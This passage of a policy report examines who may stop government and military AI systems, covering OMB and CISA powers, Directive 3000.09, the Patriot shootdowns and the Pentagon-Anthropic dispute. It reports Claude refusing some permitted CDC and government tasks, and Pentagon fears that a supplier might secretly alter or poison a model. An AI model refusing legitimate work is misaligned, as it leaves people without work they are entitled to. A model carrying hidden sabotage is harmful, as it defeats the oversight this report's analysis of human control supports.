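The Department of Homeland Security has since widened the power to make exceptions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the policy lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its directive, including the bans on particular uses, and that the change alarmed experts. The department can also order other agencies to disconnect their systems.

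### Whether the budget office may order agencies to stop

One commenter in the 2023 consultation doubted that OMB had any statutory power to make agencies stop using AI. In response, OMB cited two recent laws and an older one that lets it set binding policies on how the government manages information technology. The first recent law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to issue a memorandum to agency heads about their use of AI. The second, the Advancing American AI Act, requires OMB to develop means to address any issue its director finds relevant "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data".

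None of these laws, as OMB described them, mentions stopping a system. They probably give OMB enough authority anyway, because it is giving instructions inside the executive branch, where the president has the most control, and switching off an agency's software is hardly the kind of extraordinary power that concerned the Supreme Court in the tariff case. OMB's authority is most doubtful at the Federal Reserve, which the memorandum treats as an independent regulatory agency and whose independence the Court did not settle in *Slaughter*. The 2025 memorandum relies on the same two AI laws. OMB also asked that, if a court blocks one of its requirements, the others remain in force.

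Enforcement is weaker. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB said it had several ways to supervise agencies and declined to commit to that one. If the benefits agency ignores its duty to discontinue the fraud model, OMB will eventually notice in an inventory or a review and can press the agency head, but it has no staff at the agency to shut the model down.

### No replacement in 2026

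OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes no replacement for M-25-21, and the personnel office was still applying the high-impact category two months later. The closest addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contracts for large language models. Agencies had until March 2026 to require suppliers to follow OMB's principles on unbiased output and to give staff a way to report breaches. Reporting is useful when a chatbot gives slanted answers, but it does not let staff stop a fraud model in an emergency.

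At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, which an executive order cannot amend, but OMB could still rewrite the memorandum around a new term that might cover fewer systems.

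### Emergency directives from Homeland Security

Section 3553(h) of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2015, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a much stronger power. When a "known or reasonably suspected" information security threat, vulnerability or incident puts an agency's information security at substantial risk, the Secretary may direct the head of that agency to take any lawful action with respect to the operation of the system. This covers systems that a contractor runs for the agency. The Secretary can act without a presidential declaration of national emergency, though the president can direct how the Secretary uses the power.

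Congress delegated the power to the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Agencies must comply with each directive, which has to give reasons and a duration, use the least intrusive means possible and last for "the shortest period practicable". The Secretary reports to Congress each year on the actions taken.

A directive cannot cover national security systems. It also cannot cover systems operated by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or their contractors if those systems hold information whose compromise would have a debilitating impact on the organisation's mission. CISA describes this second exemption more broadly, as covering systems operated by the Defense Department or the intelligence community, so in practice CISA may exempt even their less sensitive systems. Directives apply only to federal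 agencies, so they do not cover state benefits offices, courts or private companies acting for themselves.

The directive goes to the agency head, who still has to get someone to carry it out. If a threat is imminent and a directive is unlikely to produce a timely response, the U.S. Code lets the Secretary use the department's own tools for detecting and blocking intrusions to protect another agency's systems. The Secretary must make that decision personally, notify the agency's head and chief information officer beforehand, and tell Congress within seven days. This limited power lets the department block hostile traffic on a network, but gives it no way to open the benefits agency's software and turn off a model.

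### SolarWinds: an order on Sunday night, with a deadline of Monday noon

CISA used its directive power on a large scale on 13 December 2020. Intruders had hidden malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds software that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered agencies to disconnect or power down Orion versions 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1 immediately. Agencies with the necessary expertise first had to copy the affected machines' memory to preserve evidence. By noon Eastern time on Monday, agencies had to report any signs of compromise, and each department's chief information officer or equivalent had to attest that the affected devices were disconnected or off. According to CISA (2020), it was the fifth emergency directive under the 2015 law.

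CISA could give the order, but the agencies controlled the systems. Each agency's technicians had to find the machines and unplug them, and CISA relied on the chief information officers' word that they had. Where a cloud company ran the software, the agency itself had to contact the company to make sure it complied, so the agency needed to know which of its systems ran on someone else's computers.

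CISA also controlled the restart. Agencies could not install a repaired version of Orion until CISA allowed it. Within five days, CISA found that some of the versions it had ordered agencies to turn off did not contain the malicious code. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) let agencies switch those versions back on if they searched for intruders, found none, accepted the remaining risk in a formal assessment and blocked the machines' internet traffic. The first order was therefore broader than necessary, but disconnection was the only remedy CISA knew of that Sunday.

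The directive had no fixed end date. CISA closed it and nine others in January 2026, more than five years after issuing it. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*, agencies had either completed the required work or come under a standing directive on known software flaws. Five years stretches the meaning of "the shortest period practicable", although most of the disruption ended much earlier.

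CISA still sets short deadlines. On a Tuesday in October 2026, it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in the programming language PHP that attackers were exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

SolarWinds is a good precedent for how quickly a system can be shut down, but a weaker one for how a shutdown affects the public. Orion monitored networks, so shutting it down left administrators unable to see some of their traffic but did not directly stop payments such as pensions.

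### Does a malfunction without an attacker count?

Nobody attacked the benefits agency, so the Secretary's power depends on whether a bad update can be an information security "incident". The U.S. Code defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An actual or imminent breach of the law, or of rules on security and acceptable use, also counts.

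The fraud model arguably qualifies. It is filling the agency's records with false accusations, and integrity includes guarding against improper modification of information. No law authorises the agency to withhold money from people who are entitled to it, so doing that looks like a "violation of law", and the second definition does not require an attacker.

The argument against is stronger. The trigger requires an information security incident that substantially threatens the agency's information security, and the statute defines information security as protection from *unauthorised* access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The agency authorised the model to write fraud markers, so the model has permission even though it writes them badly. A separate clause limits directives to protecting information from the same unauthorised acts or dealing with identified information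 security risks. If any breach of law on a government computer were enough, the Secretary could take charge of every agency that miscalculated a pension, which Congress can hardly have intended.

CISA's record supports the narrower reading. The retired directives listed in TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* all concern software vulnerabilities, tampered code or an intrusion. In the SolarWinds case, CISA treated the mere presence of an affected version on a commercial provider's system as an incident, without proof that anyone had exploited it, but a hostile actor had planted code in that version.

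An attacker is not necessary, though. If Friday's update had let claimants see one another's bank details, that would have been unauthorised disclosure, even if a typing mistake had caused it. The same would probably apply to an AI agent that opened files it had no permission to open.

The words "reasonably suspected" also give the Secretary a plausible basis for a directive at nine on Friday, when nobody knows why the model has changed its behaviour and somebody may have tampered with the update. The Secretary loses that basis once engineers trace the fault to an honest mistake, even if the model is still holding people's money.

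Officials responsible for keeping services running do not find the distinction between malicious and non-malicious failures very useful. In November 2026, after a run of outages that included a nationwide halt to flights, CISA's acting director Nick Andersen said agencies should build systems to withstand disruption whatever its cause, because "people just care about the outcomes". Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, also reports him saying that CISA had found no sign of malicious activity behind the halt to flights. Engineers can design for both kinds of failure at once, but Andersen's power to order a shutdown still depends on which kind it is.

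### Friday night at the benefits agency

| Who | What the rules allow | How much use it is at 9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Night engineer | Whatever her standing instructions permit; OMB neither grants nor forbids it | The fastest, if she has permission |
| Manager who accepted the risk | To reduce the risk, as far as the agency head has delegated this | Good, if she answers the phone |
| Chief AI Officer | To revoke a waiver or confirm that the model is high-impact | Indirect, and useless if the paperwork is in order |
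| Agency head | To order the stop | Good, but someone has to find and brief the agency head |
| OMB | To insist that the agency follow M-25-21 | Very little, since it works through reports and reviews |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, or CISA | To direct the agency head to act, if a security problem is reasonably suspected | Doubtful, and the order would still come back to the engineer |
| President | To order the agency head to act | Lawful in most cases, but slow |

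President Trump used this power in February 2026, when he told agencies to stop using the products of one AI company, Anthropic. If a statute gave the decision about this model to the agency's director alone, the president's own order would raise the dispute described earlier.

An emergency directive would be more useful if the same fault affected many agencies. If ten agencies rented the same fraud model and someone tampered with it at the supplier, CISA could tell all ten agency heads at once, so that an engineer at each agency would not have to discover the problem separately.

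For a single agency, the law matters less than the engineer's instructions and the design of the payment system. OMB requires agencies to discontinue AI "safely", and switching off the model may not be safe. If the system refuses to pay anyone without a fraud score, turning off the scoring stops every payment instead of a few thousand. It may be better for the engineer to restore Thursday's version of the model, or to leave the model running and release the payments it has held. Some fraudsters will then be paid, but the agency can try to recover that money later, while a missed rent payment is much harder to make up for.

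If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the engineer may need the supplier's help at night to restore the earlier version. OMB's memorandum gives contract advice on data rights, performance testing and dependence on a single vendor, but it does not suggest an emergency-stop clause.

Claimants cannot enforce the memorandum, because OMB wrote that it gives the public no rights. They can instead rely on older law such as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The Court later allowed disability payments to stop before a hearing. A court could order the agency to release the money, but probably not before six on Saturday morning.

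After a shutdown, someone has to decide whether to turn the model back on. Under the SolarWinds directive, CISA decided whether agencies could restore the affected software, and it published the conditions. M-25-21 requires the agency to reassess a significantly modified system and to have someone sign off on the risk again, and that person may well be the manager who signed the first time.

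## Military AI: the chain of command and the operator's power to stop

OMB's rules for high-impact AI exclude weapons, and CISA cannot issue emergency directives for them. In the armed forces, the chain of command decides who may stop a system, and the operator at the bottom of it may have very little time to act. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a British jet as a missile. The crew had about a minute to recognize the error, but they fired and killed both airmen.

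### From the president to the operator

Under title 10 of the U.S. Code, orders run from the president to the Secretary of Defense, and then to a combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of all American forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or assigned to a function, such as nuclear deterrence. The combatant commander sets up the chain below, which ends with the operator at the console. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises and passes on orders but commands no forces. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments, which buy the weapons and train the crews, are also outside the operational chain.

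The president, as commander in chief, can order any military system stopped. The secretary of defense can do the same and also writes the department's rules. A combatant commander can withdraw a weapon from use across a region or restrict it to manual operation, and a unit commander can do so for one ship or battery. The operator acts within the rules of engagement, the orders that define when troops may use force. A commander can generally add restrictions but cannot lift a superior's. A stop can therefore begin at any level, but only the officer who ordered it, or someone higher, can end it.

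The dispute over whether a president may make a decision in a subordinate's place hardly arises here, because Congress set this chain of command to apply "unless otherwise directed by the President".

Air-defence crews already have standard phrases for different kinds of stop. "Cease fire" means they launch nothing more at a target but let missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is for emergencies and means they must also destroy missiles in flight if they can. An officer who says either phrase doesn't have to explain it.

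The chain of command may soon include an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants it to bring the military's scattered drone work together by October 2027. A new combatant command needs a statute, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders think the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. A Senate committee proposed a similar command that would employ its systems through the other combatant commands, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Under that plan, the regional commander would presumably keep the power to stop those systems.

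### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the rules for weapons that can act without an operator's help. It classifies them by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

| Type of weapon | Who chooses the target | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as many homing missiles | An operator picks a particular target or group of targets | By not firing; after launch it depends on the weapon |
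| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator watches | The operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Through whatever controls the designers provide, if the operator can still reach it |

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment does not mean manual control, so a commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official went further, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always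 been in the loop". The directive doesn't contain that phrase, and it allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input.

A weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar truck inside a ten-kilometre square within half an hour, and the truck drives out of the square. The drone can get new instructions from its operator, unless enemy jamming has cut the radio link, in which case it must break off the attack. The commander effectively ordered that stop in advance by setting the limits before take-off. The stop ends only that attack, and the drone may still be free to look for another target inside the square.

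The third requirement is that the controls give operators clear feedback on what the system is doing and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Under the department's ethical principles for AI, people must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. These rules give the operator the means to stop a weapon, but the rules of engagement and her unit's orders determine when she may do so and whether she has to ask first.

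The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or AI that isn't part of a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Planning software may be the most important gap. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude is said to have helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. A model that suggests targets to human planners is not obviously a weapon system. If it isn't one, the directive doesn't require the department to give those planners a way to deactivate it.

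### Who approves a weapon, and who may skip the review

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. They must be satisfied, for instance, that the weapon will stop an engagement or ask for human input if it cannot keep within its limits. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the department must have shown that programmers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

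Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

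A combatant commander may not use a weapon outside these categories without specific approval. Three officials in Washington must agree before a commander can turn a base-defence gun into a weapon that finds and attacks soldiers on its own, but the directive requires nobody's consent to put the same gun under manual control immediately. It seems right that adding autonomy requires more approval than removing it, and the rule is clearer than the position in civilian agencies.

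The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman can request a waiver. The requirement to design for human judgment is in a separate paragraph and still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that the designers met it. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

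Congress now requires the defence secretary to notify it of every waiver and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public learns much less. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

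The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force in March 2026. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued it since. He could have done so without the public knowing, because he has to report changes only to the defence committees of Congress.

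Trump wanted the update to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use "at every level of command", which, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, leaves accountability with the military rather than with outside regulators. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but doesn't assign that action to anyone. It also bars companies from being able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, which relates to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits.

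The secretary can rewrite his own directive at any time, but a statute would bind him. Some senators would prefer to have the rules in a statute. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would require operator supervision, a way to intervene in or end an engagement, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how a system chose its targets. The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave more of the detail to it. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both chambers' bills.

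### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew has to approve each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless the crew prevents it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen.

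The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar and would have been heading for the crew. They queried the track electronically and got no friendly reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They fired in self-defence, which their rules let them do without asking a higher headquarters.

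A British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

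On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode but couldn't fire because its launchers were on standby. When the false track appeared, headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. By Scharre's account, the computer then had a target and working launchers, and it fired without an order.

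The crew in Kuwait could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. In Iraq, once the launchers were ready, the missiles would launch unless somebody understood what the computer was about to do and intervened within seconds. An operator is much less able to stop a launch in automatic mode, even if her written permissions are the same.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky during this campaign was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's main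 actions.

Some requirements of the later Directive 3000.09, such as readable displays and clear deactivation procedures, address faults of this kind. But a supervised system that defends a base against missiles probably falls within the exemption from senior review. If so, the Army could field a successor to the Patriot without the three officials examining it, though the ordinary testing and legal review would still apply.

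### Human control of nuclear weapons

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no law requires the defence secretary or anyone else to agree. Military crews carry out the order. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how the weapons work, the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. A missile crew turning its keys is one such action.

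Congress wrote this as a statement of policy, using the word "should", and included no penalty or certification procedure, so a court would be unlikely to enforce it. It does guide the department's planners and give members of Congress something to cite at a hearing. The policy protects the execution of a decision more clearly than the decision itself. If an AI system falsely reported incoming missiles and the president ordered a launch, the crews could satisfy the policy by turning their keys. The policy also gives no one a new power to stop a launch, and a ballistic missile can't be recalled in flight as a bomber can.

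In October 2024 the Biden administration set a wider rule, telling national security agencies not to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing", the rule would have covered the false warning. In June 2026 the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security along with its "associated guidance", which probably included this rule. The new memorandum has a classified annex, and other nuclear orders are secret, so the rule may survive in one of those documents.

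The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would go further than the 2025 policy by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

### Deciding in advance who may stop

The case for delegating the power to stop is mostly about time. Neither a crew with one minute to act nor an operator whose drone has lost its radio link can brief a superior first. The problem grows with the number of machines. Just Security quotes the arms company Anduril describing teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator", who could hardly ask permission for every intervention. A commander therefore has to decide beforehand when the operator may halt a system on her own judgment and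 when the system must halt itself.

Commanders have reason to hesitate before stopping a defensive weapon, because doing so can also kill people. In February 1991, a software timing error caused a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia to miss an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. An operator who switches off a working battery because of a mistaken concern could cause similar deaths.

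Critics of delegation worry that it leaves nobody responsible. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and the drones start looking for single tanks nearby. If they then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, and the operator may have been watching dozens of drones at once. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it. An operator who has a stop button but no time to use it fits that description.

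The Pentagon holds that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, never with the software. This settles in principle who answers for an attack, but an investigator still needs to know who set the limits, what the operator saw and why the weapon selected its target. The records and the repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's draft would help. But the draft relied on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work as expected, and the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

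The objection is much stronger against delegating the power to fire than against delegating the power to stop. An operator who halts a weapon can explain her decision, and her commander can usually reverse it within minutes. When the weapon halts itself, or fails to, it is harder to hold anyone accountable, because the decision may go back to limits a commander set days earlier and software a contractor wrote years before that.

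Delegating the authority to stop would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down already had permission to hold their fire. The crew needed a better picture of the airspace and practice at doubting the computer, but the Army had trained them to trust it.

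## The Pentagon and Anthropic: can a supplier hold the switch on military AI?

A company that makes AI software for the military has no place in the chain of command, although it may know better than any officer what the software will refuse to do. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but a court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

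### From a contract term to a government-wide stop

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

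In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

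Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

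The next afternoon, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though departments like Hegseth's would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The paperwork followed. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and the company received notice the next day. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed him about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. (The D.C. Circuit dated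 this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

### The president's order in practice

Trump's post was a government-wide stop order, and much of the civilian government obeyed it within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service for agencies the same Friday. The personnel office blocked access, Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. None of these agencies needed Anthropic's help, because each could cut off its own users.

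The agencies knew less about what they were switching off. On the Monday after the order, the health department was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that used Claude to decide benefit claims would have needed to know its dependencies and alternatives on the Friday, when the order was given.

The order also took effect most slowly in military systems, where the danger was supposedly greatest. The Pentagon could keep using Claude in them for six months, while the housing finance agency announced that it was ending all use immediately. The delay is hard to reconcile with a fear that the supplier might sabotage the tool at any moment, though a phase-out is sensible if troops rely on the tool and have no replacement.

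Trump cited no statute. He called himself commander in chief, which explains an order to the Pentagon but not one to the housing finance agency. The Article II argument described earlier, that a president may direct the executive branch's own staff, would have been better. In court, the agencies described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping".

Anthropic relied on the steel seizure case to argue that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorised the order. Lin rejected this argument because the company had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing, and under a 1994 Supreme Court precedent, a complaint that the president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. She held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, but she did not hold that he had the power to issue the order.

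She still ruled against most of the agencies. She found that the president had violated the First Amendment by issuing the order to punish Anthropic for its public statements, and that the government had violated the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to object. Eight civilian agencies that cut off Claude in response had therefore acted without lawful authority. Anthropic's claim that five others, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, had issued unlawful orders failed because they had taken only interim steps.

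Lin accepted that real urgency can justify an agency acting first and hearing the supplier afterwards. If Claude had started leaking tax records that Friday, the Treasury could have blocked it within the hour. She found no such urgency here. Her preliminary injunction of 26 March, four weeks after Trump's post, had already suspended the order while letting any agency stop using Claude for ordinary, lawful reasons.

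### The two statutes

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress wrote it in 2010 out of concern that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military equipment. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law, covers information technology across the government. Lin's order sets out the older statute, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) summarises the newer one.

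| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Who decides | The defence secretary, after officials make a joint recommendation and the under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk | The head of the agency |
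| Lesser measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered and why they would not do | The agency head must find in writing that none is reasonably available |
| Supplier's chance to respond | The statute provides none beforehand, but the Constitution may require one | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if national security is urgently at stake |
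| Effect | The secretary can exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | The agency can refuse contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both are purchasing powers. They let officials exclude a supplier, but neither is a step-in power.

Neither statute supported Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic. The rule was so broad that a caterer on an army base could have broken it by using Claude to write menus. The government's lawyers conceded that the announcement had no statutory basis, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

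### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March was the Pentagon's only explanation at the time. He wrote that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and back doors.

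Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work, and the government did not rebut them. Once the Pentagon deploys a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. Any update is a new model that Anthropic has to train, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic cannot see what military users type, so it would not know if they broke its rules, and it had no technical means to enforce the two red lines in its contract.

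This holds only for copies on the military's systems. Anthropic can cut off customers who use its own servers, as it did after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. Where the model runs therefore matters more than anything in Michael's memo, and he got the location wrong.

The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, Lin thought it had plenty of time to ask Anthropic about this risk first.

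But a supplier also has control before delivery, when it trains the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than one made for government. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody had acted maliciously, but until the fix, CDC staff had a tool that would not do part of their job, and they could not change its training.

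A supplier that trains refusals into a model sets limits in advance, as a commander does when limiting a drone's attack before take-off. But no officer approved the supplier's limits, and the operator may discover one only when the model refuses a request. The Pentagon had a reasonable interest in knowing what those limits were, and it could have found many of them through the testing it was already doing.

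The two sides also argued about a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while it was under way. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The judges in Washington nevertheless gave the incident considerable weight.

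### Why the Washington court sided with the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed only the designation under section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had also argued that the statute gives the court no power to pause a designation, but the judges did not decide that question, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. If the government is right, a supplier could win its case too late, as the importers did in the tariff case.

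At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

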